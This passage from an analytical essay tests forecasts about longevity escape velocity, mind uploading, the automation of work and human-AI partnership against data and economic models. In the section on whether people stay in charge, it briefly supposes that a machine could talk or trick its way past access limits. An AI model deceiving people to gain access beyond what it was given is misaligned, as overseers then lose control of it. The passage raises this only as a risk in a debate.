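Merging with machines also requires many more connections to the nervous system. Warwick's implant had 100 electrodes in 2002 and Neuralink's first patient had 1,024 in 2024, a doubling every six or seven years. Two devices are too few to establish a trend, but Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found a similar pace in 2011 for the number of neurons that scientists could record at once. At that pace, reaching one in a thousand of the brain's 86 billion neurons would take roughly another century.

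### Longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil's forecast about death depends on longevity escape velocity, not on implants. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least one year to remaining life expectancy each calendar year.

If medicine adds *g* years to a person's remaining life expectancy every calendar year, then the remainder shrinks by only 1 − *g* years for each year that passes. Someone with 40 years left will therefore live another 40/(1 − *g*) years. That is 50 years if *g* is 0.2, 80 if it is 0.5, 400 if it is 0.9, and unlimited if it is 1. The formula for the intelligence explosion has the same form, and nearly all of the increase comes as *g* gets close to 1.

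*g* is easy to overestimate because real people don't have a fixed stock of years. 24 Канал's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо*, a Ukrainian report on the dispute, cites American figures that give a man of 60 another 21.79 years on average and a man of 61 another 21.04. A man who survives the year therefore loses only 0.75 years of remaining life expectancy, three months less than a full year, even though the figures assume no medical progress. Kurzweil says that research already gives people back about four months a year, and anyone who checks this by following one person's remaining life expectancy has to subtract those three months first.

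A better definition uses death rates. De Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, pointed out that at the ages when most people die, the risk of death rises by about 10% a year. If medicine cut the risk at every age by 10% a year, a person's risk would stay roughly the same as they aged. Someone with a constant 1% risk of dying each year would live another 100 years on average. That isn't immortality, and Kurzweil told Science Friday that living forever is "not exactly" what he predicts.

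Kurzweil has moved his date for escape velocity several times. In 2001 he wrote that people would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year "within ten years". He gave a new date in the Scientific American essay *Reprogramming Biology* (about 2006). Lifeboat Foundation's *‘Radical life extension’ coming, futurist says* (2016) describes a talk in which he gave another. In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how* (2024), he limited the claim to "the most diligent and informed people". The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* quotes the latest version of his forecast.

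| Year of forecast | When escape velocity arrives | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Within ten years | 2011 |
| About 2006 | Within 15 years | About 2021 |
| 2016 | In 10 or 15 years | 2026–2031 |
| 2024 | Around 2030, for the most diligent and informed | About 2030 |
| 2026 | By 2032 | 2032 |

The predicted date has been postponed by 21 years in the past 25, or about 0.84 years per year. It was ten years away in 2001 and is six years away now. If it kept moving at that rate, it would arrive in the 2060s. The repeated delay is a reason to give the new date less weight than Kurzweil does, although extrapolating from it is not a sound way to forecast medicine. Limiting the claim to diligent people also makes it harder to check, because no statistical office counts such people.

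### What life expectancy did

The 2001 forecast had a deadline and was about people in general, so it can be checked. By 2011 life expectancy should have been rising by more than 365 days a year. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, measured life expectancy at birth in 450 regions of Western Europe up to 2019, the last year before Covid. These are the average gains in days per year:

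| | 1992–1999 | 2000–2009 | 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, all regions | 101 | 100 | 65 |
| Men, longest-lived tenth of regions | 90 | 97 | 77 |
| Women, all regions | 72 | 68 | 40 |
| Women, longest-lived tenth of regions | 60 | 66 | 44 |

Kurzweil's forecast required gains in life expectancy to more than triple, but they fell by over a third. In the United States, life expectancy rose by about two years between 2001 and 2024, from about 77 to 79.

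Kurzweil also started from a high figure. He wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year every year, when the usual estimate was half that. *In Methuselah's Mould* (2004), by the demographer James Vaupel, put the gain at 2.5 years per decade since 1840. Kurzweil's figure is closer to a different measure, the increase in average lifespan from one birth year to the next. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (2025) puts that increase at 0.46 years for people born between 1900 and 1938 in the best-performing countries, and forecasts that it will shrink by 37% to 52% for people born since then.

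Gains in life expectancy have slowed partly because preventing a death in old age adds fewer years than preventing one in infancy. Preventing one death per hundred people in infancy gives a child about 80 more years and raises the average by 0.8 years, while preventing one per hundred at age 85 raises it by about 0.06. Rich countries have already prevented most early deaths, so they can't repeat the large gains that came from doing so.

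Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher at the University of Illinois Chicago, predicted this slowdown in 1990, according to TIME (2024). He calls escape velocity "voodoo demography". In 2024 he and his colleagues published a study of the United States, Hong Kong and eight countries whose people live especially long. Between 1990 and 2019, life expectancy in Hong Kong and the eight countries rose by an average of 6.5 years, or about 0.22 years per calendar year, and in most places the gains slowed. According to sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*, they concluded that at most 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 unless medicine can slow ageing itself.

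Even moderate optimists expected too much. Vaupel thought that Japanese women's life expectancy, which was 85 years in 2004, could reach 100 in six decades. A steady rise to 100 would have added about five years in the first two decades, but the actual gain was about one and a half.

The slowdown doesn't mean that people are close to a biological limit. Bonnet and colleagues found that it is associated with deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, which is too young for a maximum lifespan to explain, and that the leading regions kept improving. This evidence counts against a hard limit, but it gives Kurzweil's forecast little support, because the leading regions gained less than a quarter of what the forecast requires.

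### The bet on a 150-year life

In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad said that the first person to live to 150 was probably already alive. Olshansky disagreed, and each put $150 into an investment fund that will go to the winner or his heirs in 2150. They doubled the stakes in 2016, according to The Herald. Mainebiz reports that the bet also sets a condition on the 150-year-old's mental state, so survival on life support alone would not count. The equal stakes suggest that each man thought he had a better than even chance of winning.

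Without new medicine, Austad will almost certainly lose. The record lifespan is 122 years, set by Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997. At around 110, people have roughly a 50% chance of surviving each further year, so the chance of getting from 110 to 150 is 0.5^40, or about one in a trillion. If treatment raised the yearly chance to 80%, the chance of reaching 150 would be about one in 7,500, and the world may well have that many 110-year-olds over the coming century. Austad will win easily if Kurzweil is right. But he could also win through a treatment that helps the very old and still falls far short of escape velocity, so his winning would be only weak evidence for Kurzweil's forecast.

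### Whether past trends matter

Supporters of life extension reply that these statistics come from the wrong kind of medicine. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* argues that doctors have so far treated the diseases of old age one by one, not ageing itself. A treatment that repaired the underlying damage would be new, so the record of heart drugs would be little help in predicting its effects.

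This argument is right, and Olshansky's own conclusion makes an exception for treatments that slow ageing. But it only removes a reason for thinking that escape velocity is impossible. A reason to expect it by 2032 would have to come from results of the new treatments.

In 2004 de Grey proposed a test in which researchers would take mice of a long-lived strain that had already reached two-thirds of their normal lifespan, and triple the time they had left. A mouse that would have died at three would live to five. He gave this a high probability within ten years if funding was adequate, perhaps $100 million a year. Nobody has reported such mice, but his own foundation never had that much money, so he can say that his condition was not met. In 2025 a team at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing used two drugs to lengthen the lives of mice by about 30%, but started treatment when the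 mice were young adults, earlier than de Grey's test requires.

The evidence in people is at an earlier stage. The News International reported that the company Life Biosciences planned the first human trial of partial reprogramming for 2026. The treatment uses a virus to deliver three of the proteins that can turn adult cells back into stem cells, and the company hopes it will make cells younger without changing their type. The trial would treat damaged optic nerves, so it could show that the method is safe and helps people see, but not that it extends life.

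Olshansky says that confirming an extra 20 years of life would take decades, and that researchers must count deaths from all causes, because a person saved from cancer can still die of a stroke. He is right about the full 20 years, but a large effect would be visible much sooner. Suppose, with invented but realistic numbers, that a trial enrols 10,000 people aged about 70 with a 2% yearly risk of death, and treats half of them. If the untreated group's risk rises by 10% a year, about 610 of them will die in five years. If the treatment holds the risk constant, about 500 of the treated group will die in that time. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that big. Supporters of the 2032 date should want such a trial to be running already.

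Kurzweil expects to avoid the wait because he thinks that by the end of the 2020s computers will test drugs on simulated patients and produce some of the key safety data in hours. But researchers can only trust a simulation of ageing after checking it against real people who have aged. Promising early results can mislead, as they did with torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug that raised "good" cholesterol and had done well in mid-stage trials. Kurzweil praised it in an essay in Scientific American, but Pfizer abandoned it in December 2006, when 82 patients taking it had died, compared with 51 in the group not taking it.

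### Copying a mind

In Kurzweil's final step, people survive the death of their bodies by keeping backups of their minds. He expects this to become realistic as the mid-2040s approach. It would involve scanning a brain in enough detail to record every connection and then running the result on a computer, an idea separate from both implants and medicine.

In 2001 he expected complete maps of the human brain by the third decade of the century, which ends in 2030. In 2024 researchers published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons. The human brain has about 600,000 times as many, which is 19 doublings. To meet that date, the largest map would have to double in size every two and a half months from now on. Simulating a brain also takes more than a map of it. Biologists have had the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons since 1986, and they still can't simulate everything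 the worm does.

No scan could settle whether a perfect copy of a person would be the same person. Kurzweil compares a person to the pattern that water makes as it flows around rocks in a stream. The water changes constantly but the pattern stays, so a copy with the same pattern seems to be the same person. He then imagines that someone copies him in his sleep, wakes him up and tells him that his old brain is no longer necessary. He would object, because he would still be there. But if surgeons replaced his neurons with artificial ones a few at a time, he would feel like himself throughout, even though his old brain would also be gone by the end.

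He leaves the puzzle open, and in 2024 he called it philosophical rather than scientific. Friends could test whether a copy talks and remembers like the original, but not whether the original had survived. Anyone who scores the forecast that people stop dying will therefore first have to decide whether a person counts as dead when their body has died but their copy is still running.

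## The forecast that machines leave no work for people

Predictions about the end of work mix up three outcomes, and any of them could happen without the others:

- **No jobs:** employers have no use for most people, however little they ask.
- **No well-paid jobs:** most people can find work, but their pay can't exceed the cost of a machine that does the same thing.
- **No need to work:** people have a good income whether they work or not.

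The unemployment rate cannot be used to tell these cases apart, because it includes only people who are looking for a job. It would be zero both in a rich country where everyone had happily retired and in a poor one where everyone worked for a dollar a day. The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, would be near 0% in the rich country and near 100% in the poor one.

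### Predictions from 1930 to 1983

The economist John Maynard Keynes expected that the need to work would gradually disappear. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) he called technological unemployment "a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, which requires growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. People would then share the remaining work by each working fifteen hours a week, largely because they would be unhappy with nothing to do.

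Keynes's deadline is 2030, and he has already been proved right about income. Output per head is between four and five times its 1930 level in Britain, and about six times in the United States. He had assumed no important wars or population growth, but this growth came despite a world war and a fourfold rise in world population. He was wrong about leisure, since full-time workers in both countries still work more than twice the fifteen hours a week he predicted.

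An American who wanted only the average income of 1930 could now earn it in roughly six hours a week. Conversable Economist (2016), an economics blog, argues that hardly anyone would settle for the medicine and housing of earlier times, so people keep working to pay for better things. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* instead blames the well-off for taking most of the gains since the 1980s. Inequality may explain why some people can't afford to work less, but many of the best-paid work the longest hours, which suggests new wants matter too.

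The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of American academics and activists, told President Lyndon Johnson in a memorandum that jobs were disappearing. It argued that "cybernation", the combination of computers and self-regulating machines, was breaking the link between jobs and incomes, and that everyone should have a right to an income. The committee declined to date the whole process. For the near future, it predicted that if automation spread through the service industries, private employers would create no significant number of jobs "in coming years" and output per hour would grow even faster than its recent 3.5% a year.

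Both claims failed. American private employers added more than nine million jobs between 1964 and 1969, and output per hour grew by an average of only about 1.5% a year in the two decades after 1973. Tax cuts and the Vietnam War could explain the new jobs. The slow growth in output per hour is harder to reconcile with the forecast, because machines that replace workers should raise it. The committee was right that unemployment figures miss people who have given up looking for work, and it pointed to falling labour force participation. But participation then rose from about 59% to 67% by 2000, mainly because more women took jobs.

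Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date this forecast to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016) traced it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980, and no machine had come close by then. Good had made a similar guess in 1959, expecting a useful artificial brain in 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". He thought the intelligence explosion would then end people's need to work.

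But Simon didn't expect mass unemployment. In the same paragraph he appealed to comparative advantage, the principle that each party should do the work at which it is *relatively* best. Suppose a machine is a hundred times as productive as a person at research and twice as productive at gardening. If machines are scarce, their owners will use them for research and pay people to garden. Simon expected people to keep doing work on rough ground, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services.

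In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, Langlois (2002) judged that these predictions "hold up remarkably well". They still do for work that needs hands and legs, since no robot can do a plumber's work in an old house. They look weaker for the human advantage that Simon listed first, the brain as a flexible, general-purpose problem solver. Langlois also argued that building narrow machines would remain economical, but developers now train single models that can both draft a contract and write software.

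According to The New York Review of Books, Congress set up a commission on automation in August 1964, when unemployment was still around 5%. In May 1966 Simon wrote to the magazine that unemployment was below 4% and falling, and that economic institutions, not technology, determine the level of employment. He was right about jobs but too optimistic about how rich automation would make people. He expected average incomes to reach $28,000 by 2006. If he meant income per family in 1966 dollars, families got less than half of that.

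Wassily Leontief, another Nobel-winning economist, compared workers to horses in a 1983 essay that Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted. A farmer could put off buying a tractor by feeding his horses less, but tractors kept improving and horses still needed some feed. Leontief thought wage cuts could likewise only delay the replacement of workers. He expected people to move into services for a while, until services made up most of the economy and computers took over there too.

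Leontief gave no date, so we cannot say his forecast has failed. Services now make up roughly four-fifths of American output, and the shortage of jobs has not appeared. A recession had pushed unemployment above 10% when he was writing, but it has since been at 5.5% or lower several times, as Conversable Economist points out. He was closer in expecting labour's share of national income to fall. In the United States it has fallen by several percentage points, though economists dispute how much of that machines caused.

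### Predictions whose dates have not passed

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, said in 2016 that machines would be capable of almost any human job within thirty years, or by 2046. According to Rice University's *When machines can do any job, what will humans do?* (2016), he only asked whether the economy could adapt to unemployment above 50%, though people often cite him as forecasting it. Fortune (2016) reports a more specific claim, that driving will be fully automated in 25 years, or by 2041, and that most jobs operating vehicles, about 10% of all American jobs, will disappear. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities, but people still do nearly all the driving.

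Elon Musk predicted in November 2025 that work would be optional, giving the timing as "maybe it's 10, 20 years or something like that", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades*. That would be about 2035–2045. Work is already optional for billionaires and many pensioners, so testing the forecast requires a criterion. One possibility is that most adults under 65 could live on today's median income without earning wages.

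Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who studies AI safety, makes the most extreme forecast. In Entrepreneur's *AI Could Cause 99% of All Workers to Be Unemployed*, he expects AGI by 2027 and 99% unemployment by 2030, with jobs left only where customers prefer a person. His reason, reported in IBTimes UK's *He Coined the Term 'AI Safety'*, is that few employers will pay a worker if a $20 subscription does the job. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned of unemployment of up to 20%, according to Fortune (2025).

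About 96% of the American labour force has a job. For that share to drop to 1% by the end of 2030, employment would have to fall by about two-thirds every year for four years. In the Great Depression, unemployment took four years to rise from about 3% to 25%. Yampolskiy's figure of 99% unemployment is also an odd test, because on the official definition it would require nearly everyone to keep looking for jobs that no longer existed. The share of adults with a job would be a better measure.

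### Why a general machine could be different

The main argument for this forecast is about a kind of machine that nobody had built, so the failed dates don't refute it. Earlier machines each did particular tasks. A power loom could weave cloth, but it couldn't sell it or do the accounts of the growing cloth trade. Growth created new tasks that only people could do. The economist David Autor and his colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940.

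A machine as general as a person could do the new tasks as well. Once one copy had learned a new occupation, every copy could have the skill, while people would need months or years of training. The forecast therefore depends mainly on whether growth will keep creating tasks that people can do and machines can't, or can't do as cheaply.

A long record of machines creating work can end, as it did for horses. Railways created more work for horses, which hauled goods to and from the stations, so in 1900 someone could have argued from decades of evidence that engines were good for horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States rose to about 26 million by the 1910s. Lorries and tractors then took over the hauling and farm work, and by 1960 only about three million were left.

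Digitopoly (2019), a blog on the economics of technology, describes Simon's reply to the comparison. Breeders produce fewer horses when demand falls, whereas the number of people doesn't follow the demand for labour in this way. This difference is important, but it doesn't create demand for people's work. If that demand falls, either wages have to fall or unemployment has to rise.

### How automation can add jobs

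Automation can increase employment in an industry if customers buy much more when prices fall. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1%. Suppose output per worker doubles and competition halves the price. Sales rise by a factor of 2^*e*, but each unit now takes half as much labor, so employment changes by a factor of 2^(*e* − 1).

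| Elasticity *e* | Sales | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 41% | down 29% |
| 1 | double | unchanged |
| 1.5 | up 183% | up 41% |

The calculation assumes that the whole saving reaches customers and that *e* stays the same as the price falls. But *e* tends to shrink, because people who already own plenty of shirts don't buy many more when shirts get cheaper. The economist James Bessen found that machines removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in nineteenth-century America, while the number of factory weavers quadrupled between 1830 and 1900. In the twentieth century demand for cloth grew more slowly than output per worker, and employment in textiles fell.

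When an industry does shed workers, its customers have money left over to spend elsewhere, which creates jobs in other industries. But this happens only while those industries still need people. Leontief described a telephone exchange that replaces its 1,500 operators with automatic switches. Output per operator rises as the number of operators falls, and becomes infinite when the last one leaves. After that, no increase in calls brings an operator back, whatever the elasticity of demand.

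Until then, the tasks that machines can't do become more valuable. If machines take over a share *s* of the hours in a job, at negligible cost, each worker can produce 1/(1 − *s*) times as much. That is twice as much when *s* is 50%, ten times when it is 90%, and a hundred times when it is 99%. Output then can't grow further unless workers do more of the remaining tasks. This is one reason a machine that reads scans well doesn't by itself replace a radiologist, who also has other duties.

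Bottlenecks make it hard to extrapolate from present evidence. With an elasticity above 1, employment in the industry rises as *s* goes from 50% to 90% to 99%, then falls to zero when *s* reaches 100%. Good employment figures are therefore consistent both with full automation arriving a few years later and with the last 1% being very hard to automate.

Some tasks may stay with people because customers want a person to do them. People pay to watch sprinters even though cars are faster, and many would want a human priest or nurse. This demand could support plenty of jobs, but their total pay would depend on how much people spend on such work. Labour now receives roughly 60% of national income in rich countries. If people spent only 10% of their income on work they wanted a human to do, and machines did everything else, total income would have to grow sixfold to keep total pay at its current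 level.

Machines may also spread slowly even where they can do the work. *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional* (Rogelberg, 2025) quotes Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, who agrees with Musk that full automation lies ahead but doubts his timeline. She argues that robots remain expensive and specialised, and that further progress gets harder because engineers have already been improving machinery for two centuries. Slow adoption also limits what can be concluded from estimates such as Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's that 47% of American jobs were at high risk, because they estimated what computers could do, not how soon employers would use them.

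Slow adoption delays the end of work without preventing it, but the delay matters a great deal to workers. An occupation that loses half its jobs over forty years shrinks by 1.7% a year, which employers can mostly manage by not replacing people who retire. If it loses half in five years, it shrinks by 13% a year, and many people lose their jobs in mid-career.

### When machines can do every task

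Simon also had a theory of wages. Suppose that making one unit of a good takes *a* hours of labour and uses up *b* units of the same good as equipment. If *w* is the hourly wage and *r* the interest rate over the period of production, competition makes the cost equal the price:

*wa* + (1 + *r*)*b* = 1

Let *a* be 0.5, *b* be 0.4 and *r* be 5%. The equipment then costs 0.42, which leaves 0.58 for half an hour of labour, or a wage of 1.16 units an hour. If an invention cuts the labour needed to 0.4 hours, the wage rises to 1.45. As long as the interest rate stays the same, any invention worth adopting raises the wage, including one that saves equipment, because it lowers the cost and the wage has to rise until cost and price are equal again. Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning published a more general version of this result in 2019.

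The result depends on the interest rate. In a comment on Digitopoly's post, the economist Benjamin Moll says that he, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo break it by assuming that people don't supply unlimited savings at a fixed rate. Full automation breaks it more drastically. Suppose robots can make the good with no labour at all, using up *c* units of it as equipment for each unit they make. Anyone with savings can then invest in robots and turn *c* units into 1, so the return on savings, 1 + *r*, rises to 1/*c*. Workers' equipment has to earn the same return, and what is left over for wages shrinks:

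| Equipment robots need, *c* | Return on savings, 1 + *r* | Hourly wage, *w* |
|---|---|---|
| No such robots | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 2.50 | 0 |

The wage reaches zero once robots need no more equipment than workers do. But workers would not have to accept that if they could produce without the equipment. If someone can make a unit by hand in two hours, the wage can't fall below 0.5 units an hour, because workers could leave and trade with each other. That is less than half of what they earned before the robots. This minimum also assumes that they can get land and materials, which the owners of the robots may want too.

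In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model full automation by ranking tasks by complexity and assuming that machines take over the simpler ones first. Each newly automated task pushes workers into the remaining tasks, which lowers wages, but investment in more machines raises wages by making human work relatively scarce. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. If there is a most complex task that people can do, wages collapse once machines can do it too, and they can start to fall earlier if automation outpaces investment.

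Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) examines what happens once computing power can do all valuable work. He separates bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from accessory work, which it doesn't. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the accessory work. Each person's wage approaches the value of the computing power needed to replace them. If the computers needed to do a translator's job would produce $20 an hour in their best other use, the translator can earn about $20 an hour.

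In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls towards zero even if wages don't fall, because output keeps growing with the supply of computing power. Suppose output is 100 and total pay is 60. If pay stays at 60 while output rises to 1,000, labour's share falls from 60% to 6%, and at an output of 10,000 it is 0.6%. Workers would be no poorer, but output would hardly fall if they all stopped working.

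These models predict badly paid or unimportant jobs more than an absence of jobs. Mass unemployment follows if the wage employers would pay falls below the legal minimum or below what people need to live on. This is why Hanson's forecast of mass unemployment depends on human-level AI being cheap. A machine that could do any job for $500 an hour would threaten surgeons' jobs but not cleaners' jobs, because cleaners would cost less than the machine.

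The models also depend on the assumption that machines can do every task. Economists cannot establish this from wage data, because it is a claim about technology. It includes physical work, which robots do much less well than computers do office work. A machine that met a purely intellectual definition of AGI might still leave people tens of millions of jobs in building, care and repair.

### Living without wages

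Whether people still need to work depends mostly on who owns the machines. Leontief gave the example of a prosperous farm in Iowa. Over fifty years the family's hours fell and its wages hardly rose, if at all, but it became much richer because it owned the machinery. Conversable Economist objects that Leontief left out the neighbours, about 90% of whom had to leave farming. A family that owned no land or machinery got none of the income from mechanisation and had to find other work, which might not exist under full automation.

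Musk expects a "universal high income" to solve this but, as Rogelberg notes, he hasn't explained how it would function. Vardi doubts an income would be enough, because he thinks work is essential to human well-being, and Keynes feared something like a general nervous breakdown. Both were generalising from societies where people without jobs are often poor or looked down on, so their fears aren't good evidence about a society where hardly anyone has a job.

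The cost of such an income, as a share of output, depends on how much output has grown. If wages started at 60 out of an output of 100, and machines eliminated half of them when output had risen only to 120, governments would need to redistribute 30 out of 120, or 25%, to replace the lost wages. If output had risen tenfold, replacing all the original wages would take 6%. The cost would therefore be highest in the early years, before most of the promised growth had happened.

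## The forecast that people stay in charge and machines are partners

In the partnership forecast, machines search, calculate and handle routine work, while people choose the goals and judge the results. People would therefore have something to do as well as an income, whereas full automation would leave them with an income at best.

### From Licklider to Narayanan and Kapoor

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed this division of labour. J. C. R. Licklider was an American psychologist who soon afterwards ran the Pentagon office that funded much of early interactive computing. In 1957 he had kept notes on his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six sets of results into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He wanted a machine to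 do the preparation.

Licklider distinguished this partnership from systems that engineers had meant to be fully automatic, in which people do whatever the engineers failed to automate. He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines". The distinction still matters because a company can call either arrangement a partnership.

Licklider didn't expect the partnership to last. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily important thinking by themselves until 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, then added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". The partnership could therefore have ended in 1975 or could continue until 2465. His view of the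 long run was closer to Good's than to that of most later advocates of partnership.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer whose team later built the first computer mouse, gave the idea a broader basis in his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He argued that what people can do depends on their language, tools, methods and training as a single system, so improving one part changes how the others work. To show this, he tied a pencil to a brick, which made writing slow and clumsy. He suggested that a civilisation with only such pencils would have kept fewer records and thought differently. Engelbart gave no date by which machines would be able to work without people.

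Shneiderman questioned the scale engineers used to measure automation. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had ranked systems in ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything, so more automation always meant less human control. Shneiderman treated automation and human control as separate dimensions. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still chooses the picture and can override the settings. His example of automation without control is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. Boeing had not told pilots about the software, and two crashes killed 346 people.

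Even if human control and automation are separate dimensions, they still conflict when a machine acts faster than anyone can follow. A photographer has time to look at the picture, but nobody can check each of a thousand trades a second. A trader can set limits beforehand and stop the program afterwards, which is weaker control.

In *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT, examines what happened when engineers tried to remove people from undersea, aerial and space vehicles. He concludes that full autonomy is a myth, because people usually move to another part of the system. On all six Apollo moon landings, for instance, the commander took over from the automatic targeting before touchdown, while the computer went on helping him fly. But Mindell chose mostly extreme environments, where surprises are common and mistakes can have serious consequences. Driverless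 taxis fit his conclusion less well, because they drive themselves and remote staff only advise one that gets stuck.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar argument to the whole economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* they propose a division of labour between people and advanced AI, and they reject "superintelligence" as incoherent in its usual form. They expect more and more human work to consist of directing and checking machines. In Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restate the thesis as a claim about causes. AI helps or harms people when somebody deploys it, and between invention and deployment come several slow steps:

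- Developers turn a model into a product.
- Users learn to work with it.
- Organisations and laws change, often only after many parties agree.

Each step gives people a chance to intervene. A machine that improved its own design would not remove these obstacles, because they lie outside the machine. Their example of how stubborn such obstacles can be is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

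On this view, neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough is strong evidence for or against the thesis, so test scores can't settle it. Its proponents make two testable predictions, that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Testing the first requires only a forecasting tournament and a Brier score. The second is harder to judge, since a machine that raised more money for charity than a professional fundraiser would not refute it if the donors were glad to give.

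Their most disputed claim is that people can control AI without a scientific breakthrough and without first aligning it, which means giving it goals that match its makers'. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from 2026, calls technical progress on alignment urgent. The two sides disagree about the fifth premise of the takeover argument, that people could not reverse the result. If a machine's power comes from the access people give it, they can limit that access, but limits are not enough if the machine can talk or trick its way into more, as Vinge's prisoner would.

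Narayanan and Kapoor also decline to forecast what comes after the world they describe. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers. Like Licklider, they have not predicted that people will stay in charge permanently. They plan to publish a book-length version of their argument in 2027.

### "People will" and "people should"

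Advocates of partnership often combine a forecast with advice. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist then at MIT, was mainly giving advice when he told Elon University's *Survey X* (2018) that the right question is "not 'what will happen?' but 'what will we choose to do?'" In a collection about 2040 from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, Mauro Ríos, an adviser to Uruguay's e-government agency, simply predicted that humans would remain the "hegemonic and proactive entities" of the world.

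Each claim can be true without the other. People could stay in charge by luck if AI progress stalled before anyone needed safeguards. Human-led design can also fail simply because it isn't adopted, so an argument that partnership is better than replacement supports the forecast only if decision-makers have reasons to act on it.

Brynjolfsson's best-known essay, *The Turing Trap* (2022), suggests that many of them don't. He argues that researchers since Turing have aimed too much at imitating people and too little at helping them do new things. Machines that imitate workers replace them and weaken their bargaining power, while machines that extend workers' abilities make them more valuable. He thinks businesses, researchers and governments all have too much incentive to favour imitation. Taxes are one such incentive. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that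 the United States taxed labour at 25% or more but equipment and software at about 5%. At those rates, a firm can save money by replacing a worker with a machine that does the job slightly worse.

*The Turing Trap* argues for human-led design, but it is also evidence against the forecast that such design will happen by default. In 2018, Brynjolfsson thought it more likely than not that people would use AI to make the world better.

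It is also unclear what being in charge requires. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* raises the case of human chief executives who defer many decisions to AI. Such an executive has formal control because she could stop using the AI, but her control in practice depends on whether she could tell when to stop and whether her company could survive without it.

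### What the expert canvasses asked

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and Elon University in North Carolina have asked technology specialists about such questions for two decades. Pew's *About this canvassing of experts* (2018) gives the wording and method of one round, and its *The Future of Human Agency* does the same for a round from 2022. Elon ran the latest round itself, and Anderson and Rainie (2026) report the answers in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*.

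| Asked in | Invited | Took part | Question, shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Over 10,000 | 979 | By 2030, will AI leave most people better off, or reduce their autonomy so much that it doesn't? | 63% better off, 37% not |
| 2022 | Over 10,000 | 540 | By 2035, will designers let people easily control most of their tech-aided decisions? | 44% yes, 56% no |
| 2025–26 | Over 4,000 | 386 | When AI is much more advanced, how much of human activity will it "influence, guide or control"? | 56% most or nearly all |

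The 2018 question combined two issues, whether people would lose autonomy and whether they would be better off. The pessimistic answer was that AI would reduce autonomy "to such an extent that most people will not be better off". There was no clear option for someone who expected people to become richer but less free, or to be worse off because they had lost their jobs. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, replied that AI would both enhance people's abilities and diminish their autonomy. Another 25 respondents chose neither option. If the 979 include these 25, the optimists were about 61% of the total.

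The 2022 question was whether designers would let people easily control "most tech-aided decision-making" that affected them. Elon University's *Imagining the Internet Center/Pew Research report* shortened this to "key decision-making", which changes the meaning, because a person might keep control of a few key decisions, such as whether to have surgery, while software made most of the small ones. The method page in Pew Research Center's report also describes the 44% as people who "hope or expect" such control, so the figure may include people who hoped for it but did not forecast it.

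Many of those who answered "no" in 2022 were worried about other people and did not predict a machine takeover. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University wrote that the question in 2035 would be which humans were in control, and Christopher Savage, a lawyer, expected companies to build systems that steer customers for the companies' benefit. On the other side, Robert Atkinson, who runs a technology think tank, thought people would be able to override most automated decisions and would not buy systems that failed to improve their lives.

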